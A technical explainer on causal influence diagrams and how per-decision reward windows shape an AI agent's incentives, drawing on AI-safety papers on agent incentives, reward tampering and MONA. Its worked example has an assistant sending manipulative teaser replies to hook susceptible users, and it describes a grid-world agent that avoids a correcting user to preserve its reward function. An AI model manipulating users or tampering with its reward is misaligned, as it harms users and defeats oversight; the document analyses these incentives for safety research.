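# How causal influence diagrams represent which rewards each decision is optimised for

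## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives read from them

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent chooses, what it knows when it chooses, which outcomes count towards its goal, and how these affect one another. Researchers in AI safety use such diagrams to work out what an optimal agent would try to influence and what it would react to. They can often do this without knowing how the agent works inside, if they assume it is good at pursuing its objective.

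Decision analysts developed influence diagrams from the 1970s on to help people make good decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used them instead to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems. They also required the arrows to represent real causal influence, a condition that ordinary influence diagrams only partly meet. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

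When an agent makes many decisions, what it would try to influence also depends on which of the later rewards training optimises each decision for. Analysing this builds on the definitions for the simpler case, in which the agent decides only once.

### Nodes, rules and a two-reply example

The diagram has three types of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A utility node is a number the agent tries to maximise, and if there are several, it maximises their expected sum. Chance nodes, which some papers call structure nodes, represent everything else, such as the weather or a user's mood. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the first node helps to cause the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent sees the first node's value before it chooses. Arrows never form a loop, and in most versions no arrow leaves a utility node.

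A decision rule is a function from what the agent sees at one decision to what it does there. A policy supplies one decision rule for every decision in the diagram, so if there is only one decision, the policy is just that decision's rule. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected sum of utilities.

In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores what a system did, such as a user's rating of a reply. These diagrams represent it as a utility node. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds rewards together before starting again. A gradient lists how fast the expected reward changes as each of a model's adjustable numbers increases. Training moves those numbers slightly in the direction that raises the expected reward.

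In this example, an AI assistant writes two replies to the same user. The first reply, D1, is either plain (it answers the question) or a teaser (it holds something back so that the user will want more). Before writing it, the assistant observes a trait T, which is whether the user is susceptible to teasers. Half of all users are. T and D1 together determine S, the user's state at the start of the second exchange. The user gives the first reply a rating U1 and the second a rating U2. For now, the second reply follows a fixed rule, so the diagram has only one decision node, and the second reply's effect is included in the function that determines U2 from S.

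That gives five arrows: T → D1, T → S, D1 → S, D1 → U1 and S → U2. The first is an information link and the other four are causal. The numbers are arbitrary but stay fixed from here on.

| User | First reply | U1 | U2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Plain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Susceptible | Teaser | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Not susceptible | Plain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Not susceptible | Teaser | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

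When both ratings count, the best choice is the teaser for a susceptible user (2.3 against 2.0) and the plain reply for anyone else (2.0 against 1.7). This is the only optimal policy. It averages 2.15 over the two kinds of user, compared with 2.0 for giving everyone the plain reply, 2.0 for giving everyone the teaser, and 1.85 for the reverse rule. All users rate the teaser lower than the plain reply when they first read it, so it is optimal for susceptible users only because of its later effect on them.

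### The structural model behind the graph

The five arrows alone would not have been enough to solve the problem. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) separates the graph, which shows only what influences what, from the model, which adds the numbers. Many models can share the same graph.

The 2021 paper uses a kind of causal influence diagram called a structural causal influence model. Each chance or utility node has a function that computes its value from its parents in the graph and a private noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness. The decision node has no function until someone chooses a policy, which then becomes its function. In the two-reply example, only T needs noise, in the form of a fair coin flip. The rest is deterministic. S is "neutral" after a plain reply,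 "hooked" after a teaser to a susceptible user, and "irritated" after a teaser to anyone else. The corresponding values of U2 are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.9.

Functions of this kind determine the answers to what-if questions. Intervening on S means replacing its function with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. What-if questions can also be nested. The definition of a control incentive depends on nested questions, such as what the ratings would have been if this user had received the teaser but had ended up in the state that a plain reply would have produced.

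### Control incentives

When an agent's decision changes a variable X, the change may be a means to the agent's reward or only a side effect. To tell which, Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, suggest imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X, or control incentive for short.

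In symbols, take a context c, meaning a set of observed values that can actually occur. There is a control incentive on X in that context if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

$$E_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid c\,] \neq E_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid c\,]$$

Here U without a number is the sum of all the utility nodes. $X_d$ is the value X would have taken if the decision had been d, and $U_{X_d}$ is the sum when X takes that value but the actual decision keeps its effects along every other route. The inequality comes from *Agent Incentives*. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), one of two preprints behind that paper, states explicitly that the inequality must hold for some alternative decision and that the context must have positive probability.

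By this test, the assistant has a control incentive on S with both kinds of user, although it teases only one of them, because changing the state fed in changes the sum in both cases. For a susceptible user, the optimal reply is the teaser and the sum is 2.3. Keeping the teaser's effect on the first rating but feeding in the neutral state that a plain reply would have left gives 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. For a user who is not susceptible, the optimal reply is plain and the sum is 2.0, while feeding in the irritated state gives 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9. Controlling this second user's state amounts to not annoying them, so the term "control incentive" covers more than manipulation.

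This precision has a drawback. The left-hand side of the inequality combines two worlds, one where the user got the teaser and one where the same user did not. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, the doctoral thesis that extends the 2021 paper, notes the criticism that nobody can infer such combinations from data without assumptions that no experiment can test, even in principle. This isn't a problem in a worked example, because the functions are given.

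Reading the possibility of a control incentive off the graph is much easier. Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision graph admits a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node:

D → … → X → … → U

The "only if" half holds because, if no such path exists, either the decision cannot affect X, so $X_d$ equals X, or X cannot affect any utility, so X's value does not matter. In both cases, the two sides of the inequality are equal, whatever numbers the model uses.

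In the example, D1 → S → U2 is a path of the right form. T is not on any such path, because what the assistant writes doesn't change the type of user it is talking to. The assistant would gain if it could choose T, since it would average 2.3 instead of 2.15 if every user were susceptible. Decision analysts call this a positive value of control, but a control incentive also requires that the assistant can influence the variable.

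The two-reply case resembles a smaller version of the content recommender, the running example in *Agent Incentives*. There the posts influence a user's opinions, the opinions influence clicks, and clicks are the utility, so the opinions lie on the path from the posts to the utility. The paper proposes rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which removes the arrow from the changed opinions to the utility. In the two-reply case, leaving U2 out of the sum would also break the path through S, but that has its own complications. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can stand in for it. A click predictor that already includes the effect of changed opinions would bring back the original problem.

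### Response incentives and d-separation

A control incentive concerns what lies downstream of a decision. Upstream, the question is which facts the decision depends on. A policy responds to a variable X if there is some intervention that sets X to a value x, and some setting ε of the noise terms, for which the decision comes out differently:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on X would change the decision even though the agent's policy is already fixed. In the example, a susceptible user gets the teaser, but if T is switched, the same policy produces a plain reply. Since that policy is the only optimal one, T has a response incentive. If the assistant can't observe T, the best it can do is 2.0, so the observation is worth 0.15.

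An arrow into the decision is not enough to create a response incentive, because the observation might be useless. Whether it can be useful depends on how information flows through the graph, which d-separation tests. A path between two nodes can follow arrows in either direction. Information passes through a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) unless B is already known, which blocks the path. A collider (A → B ← C) blocks the path until B or something downstream of B is known. For example, suppose either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. News of an earthquake doesn't ordinarily change the probability of a burglar, but it lowers that probability once the alarm has rung. Two nodes are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent in every model with that graph. If at least one path is open, they are d-connected.

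Carey's smallest case is the graph O → D → U, in which the agent observes O, makes decision D and receives U. The only path from O to U runs through D, and the agent knows D, so O gives it no further information about U. The agent can therefore find a single best value of D and choose it every time, ignoring O, whatever numbers are assigned to the graph.

The full criterion has three parts, which Carey and colleagues state as follows. A single-decision graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if:

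1. there is a directed path from X to some observation W (which may be X itself);
2. there is a directed path from the decision D to a utility node U;
3. W is d-connected to that U, given D and the other observations.

*Agent Incentives* gives an equivalent version, in which one deletes the information links from all useless observations and then looks for a directed path from X to D in the remaining diagram.

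For the assistant, T is itself the observation and U2 is downstream of D1. The path T → S → U2 is open because S is unobserved when the assistant writes the first reply. U1 contributes nothing because both paths to it from T are blocked. One runs through D1, which blocks it. The other, T → S ← D1 → U1, is blocked both by D1 and by S, which is an unobserved collider. The assistant therefore responds to the trait only because of the second rating.

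A graph can admit a response incentive on a variable that the agent doesn't observe. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and school quality influences grades, but gender (in this made-up cohort) affects neither school nor grades. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race, even though the predictor never observes it, but not on gender, which the predictor does observe. Similarly, if some background fact about the assistant's users made them susceptible, an arrow from that fact into T would make the graph admit a response incentive on that fact.

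### Impact incentives

Control incentives leave out side effects by design. An optimal agent may change a variable every time it acts, and as long as the change does nothing for its utility, there is no control incentive. Carey added the impact incentive to cover this. It needs a baseline policy for comparison, a measure of distance between values, and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy, for some setting of the noise, leaves W further than the threshold from where the baseline policy would have left it. (The printed definition restricts W to variables that do not descend from the decision. That has to be a slip, since the theorem that follows it requires the opposite.)

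The graphical criterion is looser than the one for control. The graph admits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and some utility node both descend from the decision. They do not have to lie on the same path, so a fork is enough:

W ← D → U

The example can include one more node, V, for whether the user forwards the first reply to a friend. Susceptible users forward teasers, nobody forwards anything else, and no rating depends on forwarding. The only path from D1 to V is then the arrow D1 → V, and V has no outgoing arrows. The baseline is the rule "always plain". The optimal rule sends susceptible users a teaser, which they forward, so V differs from the baseline and has an impact incentive. V has no control incentive, because the assistant would write exactly the same replies if V were erased from the diagram. S has both incentives, because the state differs from the baseline and the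 difference also increases the reward.

The distinction between an incentive to change users and a side effect that changes them matters for the remedy, even though users are changed either way. Taking a variable out of the agent's objective removes a reason to influence it, but a side effect never depended on that reason and can continue. In Carey's example, a recommender's persuasive videos shift people's preferences, but people would have clicked on them even with their original preferences.

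### What the graph alone can settle

For all of these criteria, if the required path is missing, no model with that graph has the incentive. If the path is present, the graph admits the incentive, which means that at least one model with that graph has it. The proof for control incentives constructs such a model by making every node along the path copy the value of the node before it and fixing every other node at zero. A real system with the same graph may work very differently, so it may not have the incentive.

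Changing a single number can remove an incentive without changing the graph. Suppose that U2 after a teaser to a susceptible user is 1.1 instead of 1.5. The teaser now earns 1.9 in total, against 2.0 for the plain reply, so the assistant gives everyone the plain reply and the response incentive on T disappears. The control incentive on S remains, because combining the plain reply's first rating with the hooked state gives 1.0 + 1.1 = 2.1, and the definition requires only that this total differ from 2.0. If the second rating were 1.0 in every state, S would have no effect on U2 and both incentives would disappear, even though the diagram would still contain the path D1 → S → U2.

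An argument of this kind therefore depends on the missing arrows. Each one is a claim that some influence does not exist, and if the claim is false, an incentive that the graph seemed to exclude may well be present. How often an incentive that the graph allows is actually present is an open question. Carey suggests it might be provable that such incentives are nearly always present, by analogy with the known result that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models, but he does not have a proof. A path also does not show how strong an incentive is. The hooked state is worth half a rating point to the assistant, and the graph would look the same if it were worth a thousandth of a point.

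## Which rewards each decision is optimised for

So far, the second reply has followed a fixed rule. If the assistant chooses both replies, the diagram has two decision nodes, and we have to specify which ratings each decision is optimised for. Training might optimise the first reply for the ratings from the whole conversation, or only for the rating the user gives it immediately. These two kinds of training favour different replies.

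The second reply, D2, can now also be plain or a teaser. The assistant sees the user's state S before writing D2, which adds the information link S → D2. The second rating, U2, now depends on D2 as well as S, which adds the link D2 → U2.

| User's state S | U2 if the second reply is plain | U2 if the second reply is a teaser |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Hooked | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Irritated | 0.9 | 0.5 |

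The middle column repeats the earlier values of U2. Hooked users like getting the rest of the answer and dislike a second teaser. If only U2 counts, plain is the best second reply in every state, which is why the old fixed rule was "always plain".

### The scored window

The scored window of a decision D, written W(D), is the set of utility nodes whose expected sum the rule at D should maximise. With full windows, both replies are chosen to maximise the expected total rating over the whole conversation, so W(D1) = {U1, U2}. With one-step windows, each reply is chosen to maximise only its own expected rating, so W(D1) = {U1} and W(D2) = {U2}. Adding U1 to W(D2) would make no difference, because the user gives that rating before the assistant writes the second reply. Two windows therefore count as the same if they contain the same utility nodes downstream of the decision.

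The standard definition of a causal influence diagram doesn't specify which utility nodes each decision is optimised for. A utility node belongs to the whole diagram, so there is no way to mark U2 as counting for D2 but not for D1. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) also uses this definition, with one policy optimised for the sum of all the utility nodes.

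One-step windows produce a plain first reply followed by the best available second one. No choice of ratings to include in the sum makes this the only optimal result. If only U2 counts, susceptible users still get a teaser first, because the hooked state is worth 1.5 and the neutral state 1.0. If only U1 counts, the first reply is plain, but the second reply doesn't affect the sum, so every rule for D2 is optimal, including "always tease".

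Shrinking U2 comes closer. Suppose the sum is U1 plus w times U2. With a susceptible user, a teaser lowers U1 by 0.2 and raises U2 by 0.5, so a plain first reply is best whenever w is below 0.4, and there is still a reason to make the second reply good. But that threshold depends on the rewards, and if the hooked state were worth 10 points, a weight of 0.3 would no longer be small enough. The graph also keeps the path D1 → S → U2, so it still admits a control incentive on S. A window that leaves U2 out excludes it whatever its size.

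### A separate graph for each decision

One way to represent windows in a diagram is to draw a separate graph for each decision. In the graph for D1, only D1 is a decision node. D2 becomes a chance node whose function is the rule for the second reply. The graph omits the utility nodes outside W(D1).

With one-step windows, the two graphs look like this:

- **For D1:** T → D1, T → S, D1 → S, S → D2 and D1 → U1, with U1 as the only utility node.
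- **For D2:** T → D1, T → S, D1 → S, S → D2, S → U2 and D2 → U2, with U2 as the only utility node and D1 as a chance node.

An unscored rating sometimes has to stay in the graph as a chance node. For instance, if the assistant could see the first rating before writing the second reply, U1 would be an observation for D2 even though it lies outside W(D2).

Each graph has a single decision, so the criteria for control and response incentives apply unchanged. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use such graphs in *MONA*. MONA is a training method that optimises each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. Their proof treats all later rewards as non-utility nodes.

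The drawback is that each graph takes the other decision's rule as given. This doesn't affect arguments from a missing path, which hold whatever the rule is. But computing the best first reply under full windows requires putting a specific rule for D2 into the graph for D1. That rule should be the optimal one in the graph for D2, but neither graph enforces this.

### One graph with several players

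The other encoding comes from game theory and uses a single graph. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) assigns each decision node and each utility node to one of several agents, and each agent cares only about the sum of its own utilities. In the paper's first example, Alice wants to build a patio with a view of the ocean, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way, and she can poison it. Bob can see that the tree is getting sick, though not why, and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice sees whether the doctor came and then decides whether to build the patio. All three decisions are in the same graph, but the doctor's fee counts only towards Bob's utility.

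A diagram represents scored windows by giving each decision its own player, who owns the utilities in that decision's window. With one-step windows, player 1 owns D1 and U1, and player 2 owns D2 and U2. The players needn't be different systems. In the example, the same assistant writes both replies, and it is split into two players only because its two choices aren't optimised for the same sum of utilities.

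Full windows need one extra step because U2 then counts for both players, but each utility node belongs to only one player. For the same situation in ordinary games, Koller and Milch give each agent its own utility node, with the same parents, and draw the pair as a two-coloured diamond.

### From a maximum to an equilibrium

With several players there may be no total for a policy to maximise. The usual replacement is a Nash equilibrium, a set of rules in which no player can do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. When every player has one decision, this means that for each decision D

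$$\pi_D \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi_D} \sum_{U \in W(D)} E_{(\hat\pi_D,\, \pi_{-D})}[\,U\,]$$

where $\pi_{-D}$ stands for the rules at all the other decisions. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about causality in games*, use this best-response condition, with each agent's own utilities in the sum. Since the players here are time steps of one assistant, the result is an equilibrium between time steps.

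Under one-step windows, the first reply is plain for everyone, because 1.0 is higher than 0.8, and the second reply is plain too. The two ratings add up to 2.0 for each user, while the best policy for the whole conversation averages 2.15. Each reply is optimal for the rating in its own window, but the total is 0.15 lower because neither reply is optimised for the sum of both ratings.

An equilibrium of this kind always exists if the rules can be random, though there may be several. Hammond and colleagues restate a result that guarantees an equilibrium if no agent's own decisions depend on one another in a circle, and a player with only one decision always meets that condition.

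If all windows agree, a policy that maximises the common sum is always an equilibrium, because no change to one rule can raise a sum that is already at its maximum. Koller and Milch state that the reverse holds for a single agent with perfect recall: rules that are each optimal given the others are also optimal together. Perfect recall means that at each decision the agent remembers all its earlier choices and everything it knew when it made them.

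Taken literally, that statement fails in the two-reply example. Suppose both windows are full and the assistant remembers T and D1 when it writes the second reply. Its rule for the first reply is to always write a plain one, and its rule for the second is to tease hooked users and give everyone else a plain reply. Given the second rule, starting with a teaser for a susceptible user would earn 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, while starting with a plain reply earns 2.0, so the first rule is optimal. Given the first rule, no user becomes hooked, so the bad part of the second rule never applies and doesn't lower the reward. Changing either rule alone therefore can't raise the average reward above 2.0, although changing both could raise it to 2.15.

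The remedy is to require that a later rule be best in every state it might face, including states that never come up. Game theorists call this subgame perfection. Koller and Milch's own solution method meets the requirement when the later decision doesn't depend on the earlier rule, because it starts from rules that give every action some probability and then optimises the later decision first. Hammond and colleagues add a clause to the definition of relevance to handle contexts of probability zero. With this requirement, the hooked user gets a plain second reply, the first reply to a susceptible user becomes a teaser, and the average returns to 2.15. From here on, "equilibrium between time steps" includes the requirement.

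### When one decision depends on another's rule

Koller and Milch also show how to tell from the graph which decisions can be solved separately. In their terms, D strategically relies on D' if changing only the rule at D' can make a previously optimal rule at D stop being optimal. The test adds an extra parent to D' to represent the choice of its rule. D relies on D' only if that extra node is d-connected to some utility node in W(D) downstream of D, given D and whatever the agent observes there. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that this amounts to asking whether it would help to observe the rule at D' before deciding at D.

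With one-step windows, D1 is optimised only for U1. The only arrow into U1 comes from D1, and D1 is among the known nodes, so it blocks every path from the extra parent of D2 to U1. One can therefore solve D1 without knowing the rule for the second reply.

With full windows, W(D1) also contains U2, and the path

extra parent → D2 → U2

is open. D1 relies on D2, and the numbers bear this out. If the second reply is always plain, a susceptible user should get a teaser first (2.3 against 2.0). If the second reply is always a teaser, the same user should get a plain reply first, since 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 beats 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5.

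The second rule doesn't rely on the first. The first rule can affect U2 only through S, which the assistant knows when it writes the second reply. Knowing S opens the collider D1 → S ← T, but T's arrows lead only to D1 and S. One therefore solves D2 before D1 under full windows, while the order doesn't matter under one-step windows.

This depends on what the assistant sees. Suppose that before the second reply it can see only what it wrote first, and not the user's state. The path

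extra parent → D1 ← T → S → U2

is then open, because D1 is a collider whose value the assistant knows. Koller and Milch give a card game with this structure, in which the first player looks at a card and bets, and the second player sees the bet but not the card. The bet reveals something about the card only to someone who knows the first player's betting rule. In the same way, a first teaser is evidence that the user is susceptible only if the first rule sends teasers to susceptible users. With full windows, each reply would now rely on the other, and one would have to solve them together. With one-step windows, D1 would still rely on nothing, so one could solve it first and then D2, which reverses the usual order of working backwards from the end.

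Like the incentive criteria, the test can rule reliance out but can't establish it in a particular model. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) states that without an open path there is no reliance in any model, while with one, at least some numbers and policies produce reliance. In the variant just described, the path from D1's rule to U2 is open, but plain is still the best second reply in all three states, so D2 doesn't need D1's rule. The test also applies without rival players, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates it for structural causal influence models in which one agent makes several decisions.

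### Later decisions with other reward functions

Windows can differ in what they count as well as in how far ahead they reach. In the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues, for example, an agent's reward function is software that users can update and that the agent might alter. Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on denote the reward functions in force at each step. A standard agent adds up the rewards that these functions will actually produce, so it may gain by changing Θ₂ to something easier to satisfy.

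One proposed remedy, which the paper credits to Schmidhuber, is to let the agent judge all future states by the reward function it has now. At step k, the sum changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at step t, and m is the last step. The first action's window contains the scores of future states under Θ₁, and the second action's window contains their scores under Θ₂. Both windows extend to the end of the episode, but they share no utility node. Everitt and colleagues therefore draw a multi-agent diagram, with a separate player for each action.

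They then distinguish two kinds of agent. The first kind takes into account that its later actions will serve a different reward function. Its diagram contains the path

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R

where A₁ and A₂ are the actions and R is the score that Θ₁ gives to the third state. The agent can thus gain by influencing Θ₂, because Θ₂ determines what it will do next. Under certain assumptions, the only thing it can want from Θ₂ is that it should keep serving the aims of Θ₁. The assumptions are that the reward function doesn't directly affect the state of the world, that it carries no information about how the world behaves, and that rewards depend only on the state.

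The second kind of agent chooses each action as if it would also choose all later actions to serve its present reward function. In its diagram, one player takes every action, and no path leads from Θ₂ to that player's rewards. Under the first and third assumptions, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence Θ₂.

In a small grid world, the intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user corrects the mistake, and standing on certain tiles changes the reward for rocks or diamonds. An optimal standard agent makes both rewards positive and collects both rocks and diamonds. The agent that anticipates its own later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that ignores the coming change in reward does not avoid the user or stand on the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

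The last two agents have the same windows, but one chooses each action to be optimal given the rule it will actually follow later, while the other assumes a later rule that would maximise reward in the current window. In an equilibrium between time steps, each action is optimal given the rule the agent will actually follow. Anyone who uses a per-decision graph has to choose between these two rules when specifying the function for the later decision.

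### Fixing the other rules

The definitions of incentives so far apply to diagrams with one decision. Carey's thesis extends them by fixing the rules at all other decisions, which leaves a single-decision model, and asking whether the incentive is present there. The answer can depend on which rules one fixes, so Carey defines four versions for a decision $D_i$:

| Version | The incentive is present at $D_i$ when the other rules come from |
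|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | every policy |
| A-optimal | every optimal policy |
| E-optimal | at least one optimal policy |
| E-pre-optimal | at least one policy |

Each version implies the one below it, because the optimal policies are a subset of all policies and at least one optimal policy always exists.

Carey's example is a combination lock with two digits, whose correct code is 9, 9. One decision sets the first digit and another sets the second. The utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. If the first digit is 9, the second must also be 9 for the lock to open. Replacing that second 9 with the setting any other choice would have produced lowers the utility from 1 to 0, so the second decision has a control incentive on the second digit's setting. Every optimal policy begins with 9, so this incentive is A-optimal, and therefore also E-optimal and E-pre-optimal. If the first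 digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is. The second decision then has no control incentive, so the incentive isn't A-pre-optimal.

The assistant's control incentive on the user's state follows the same pattern under full windows. It is present at D1 under every optimal policy, but some rules for the second reply remove it. Suppose the assistant gives plain second replies to a quarter of hooked users, three quarters of neutral users and all irritated users, and teasers to the rest. U2 then averages 0.9 in every state, so changing the state through the first reply adds no reward.

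The differences between the four versions don't matter for ruling incentives out. Carey shows that none of the four can hold if the single-decision criterion finds no suitable path after one turns all decisions except $D_i$ into chance nodes.

Carey takes "optimal" to mean optimal for the total of all utilities, so the definition has to be adapted to scored windows. The natural adaptation replaces the optimal policies with equilibria between time steps and counts only W($D_i$) in the single-decision model. A footnote in Carey points in this direction by comparing the definition's versions to properties that hold in one or in all Nash equilibria of a game.

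Under the adapted definition, shortening one decision's window can change the incentives at another. Suppose the first digit's window covers only rewards that arrive before the second digit. No rewards arrive that early, so every first digit is equally good. The second decision's window still contains the reward for opening the lock, but the decision now has a control incentive on its digit only in the equilibria that start with 9. Previously, that incentive was present in every optimal policy.

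Without recall, an equilibrium can fail to maximise the reward even when both windows contain it. In the lock example, if the second decision can't see the first digit, 8, 8 is an equilibrium because changing either digit alone leaves the lock shut. Carey's definition excludes 8, 8 when there is a common sum, since 8, 8 doesn't maximise that sum.

### Overlapping windows

One-step and full windows are the two ends of a range. Farquhar and colleagues describe the cases in between, which they call M-step myopia. At step i, the agent acts on the policy that maximises

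$$E\big[\,r_i+\gamma\, r_{i+1}+\dots+\gamma^{M} r_{i+M}\,\big]+a_{i+M+1}$$

Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward at step i, and $a_{i+M+1}$ is the approval reward at the first step after the sum ends. An approval reward is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves later prospects. The discount γ can give later rewards less weight. (As printed, the sum contains M + 1 rewards, although elsewhere in the paper a horizon of 1 means a single reward. It is safer to count the rewards in the window.)

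Unlike a discount, the cut-off is meant to remove all influence from rewards beyond it. But Farquhar and colleagues note that rewards beyond the window still affect what later steps do, which in turn affects the rewards inside the window. They call the result a "complicated coupling" whose effects are hard to predict.

Two replies are enough to produce the coupling if there is a third rating. Let U3 be the rating of a third exchange, in which the assistant follows a fixed rule again. There is no approval reward and no discount, and each window contains two ratings: W(D1) = {U1, U2} and W(D2) = {U2, U3}. U3 is 1.0, except after a second teaser to a hooked user. Changing that one exceptional value changes the first reply, although U3 isn't in the first reply's window:

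| U3 after a second teaser to a hooked user | Best second reply to a hooked user, by U2 + U3 | Best first reply to a susceptible user, by U1 + U2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Plain (2.5 against 2.4) | Teaser (2.3 against 2.0) |
| 2.0 | Teaser (2.7 against 2.5) | Plain (2.0 against 1.5) |

In the second row, hooking the user is no longer worthwhile for D1, because the second reply would exploit the hooked state to raise U3, which would lower U2. The first reply still has no control incentive on U3, because U3 isn't a utility node in the graph for D1 and the first reply isn't chosen as a means to it. U3 affects the choice of first reply by changing the rule that the second reply will follow.

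An ordinary influence diagram doesn't show this kind of dependence. Hammond and colleagues add a node for each decision rule and a node for the numbers behind every other variable, then draw an arrow from one of these nodes to a decision rule if it matters for choosing that rule. In the example, there is an arrow from the numbers behind U3 to the rule at D2, and another from the rule at D2 to the rule at D1. In a longer conversation, each reply would rely on the next one in the same way, so the last rating could affect the first reply even though every window contained only two ratings. With one-step windows, D1 doesn't rely on D2, so this chain doesn't form.

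Farquhar and colleagues expect the coupling to be "likely more benign than straightforward optimization", which is a judgement and not a result. The table supports it, because with the larger value of U3 the first reply is no longer a teaser. But other numbers have the opposite effect. Suppose U3 is 1.5 after a second teaser to a neutral user and 1.0 in all other cases. The second reply is then a teaser for neutral users (0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 against 2.0) and plain for everyone else. For a user who isn't susceptible, a plain first reply earns 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, while a first teaser earns 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. The optimal first reply is now a teaser that irritates this user, because otherwise the second reply won't be plain. The assistant uses its first reply to control its own later behaviour, much as the agent in the grid world protects its reward function to control its next action.

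All this assumes that the first reply is optimal given the rule the assistant will actually follow for the second. If the assistant instead plans as though the second reply would maximise the rewards left in the first reply's window, U3 drops out of the calculation and the coupling disappears. The plan may then be wrong. With the value 2.0 in the table, the assistant teases a susceptible user expecting 2.3 points from U1 and U2, but gets 1.5 because the second reply is another teaser. Farquhar and colleagues' grid-world experiments use M steps of value iteration, which finds the best plan for a fixed number of steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as equivalent to M-step myopia, but it matches the version that plans as though later replies kept to the first reply's window, not the version with the coupling.

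Even without coupling, a longer window doesn't always bring a higher total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which only the first action makes a difference, so there are no later rules to consider. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the path with the highest total, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and gets −91.

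## One long diagram, many short ones, or a single choice of policy

A scored window specifies which ratings a reply is optimised for, but not how much of the conversation the diagram should cover. An unrolled diagram contains every step and decision. A repeated diagram contains one step or one episode and is analysed afresh each time, with the starting state taken as given. A policy-level diagram has a single decision node, the choice of the policy that then acts at every step. The same assistant can have a control incentive on the user's state in one of these diagrams and none in another.

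### The two-reply example drawn three ways

The unrolled diagram has two decision nodes, D1 and D2, two utility nodes, U1 and U2, and a path D1 → S → U2. Everitt and colleagues draw reinforcement learning problems this way in their paper on reward tampering. They show only three states, which are enough to show how an action affects what comes later, although real episodes are usually much longer. The graph admits a control incentive on S at D1 if the windows are full, but not if U2 is outside W(D1). The arrows are the same in both cases, so whoever draws the diagram has to state the window separately.

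The repeated diagram contains one exchange, with three arrows: starting state → D, starting state → U and D → U. In the first exchange, the starting state is the trait T and the rating is U1 (which does not depend on T). In the second, the starting state is S and the rating is U2. S does not appear in the first copy and has no incoming arrow in the second. The path D1 → S → U2 is lost because neither copy contains both D1 and U2.

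The policy-level diagram adds a decision node Π, with arrows Π → D1 and Π → D2, and turns D1 and D2 into chance nodes. *Agent Incentives* mentions choosing a policy as one of the problems its single-decision criteria cover. The path Π → D1 → S → U2 means that the graph admits a control incentive on S. This example does have one, because the best policy averages 2.15, but if S instead took the value it would have had under "always plain", the average would be 1.9 (1.8 for susceptible users and 2.0 for the rest).

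| Diagram | What it assumes | Control incentive on S | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled | Each reply has its own decision rule | At D1 if U2 is in W(D1), otherwise none | The windows, unless someone states them |
| Repeated | The starting state is given | None | Any effect of one exchange on the next |
| Policy-level | One choice fixes both rules, and both ratings count | At Π | Which reply the incentive works through |

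The policy-level diagram also cannot show response incentives, because Π has no observations. The first reply still depends on T, but the diagram represents this dependence as part of how the chosen policy works.

### Influence that is absent and influence that is not scored

One of two possible reasons for leaving D1 → S out of a repeated diagram is that the influence does not exist. Suppose the assistant writes its second reply to a new user, drawn at random, who has never seen the first reply. S is then the new user's state, and D1 cannot affect it. This rules out both a control incentive and a side effect on S, whichever ratings D1 is optimised for.

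The other reason is that the influence exists but training does not score it. The assistant talks to the same user twice, and the first reply changes that user's state, S, but D1 is not optimised for U2, so there is no control incentive on S. There can still be a side effect, because S and U1 both descend from D1, which is all the graphical criterion for an impact incentive requires.

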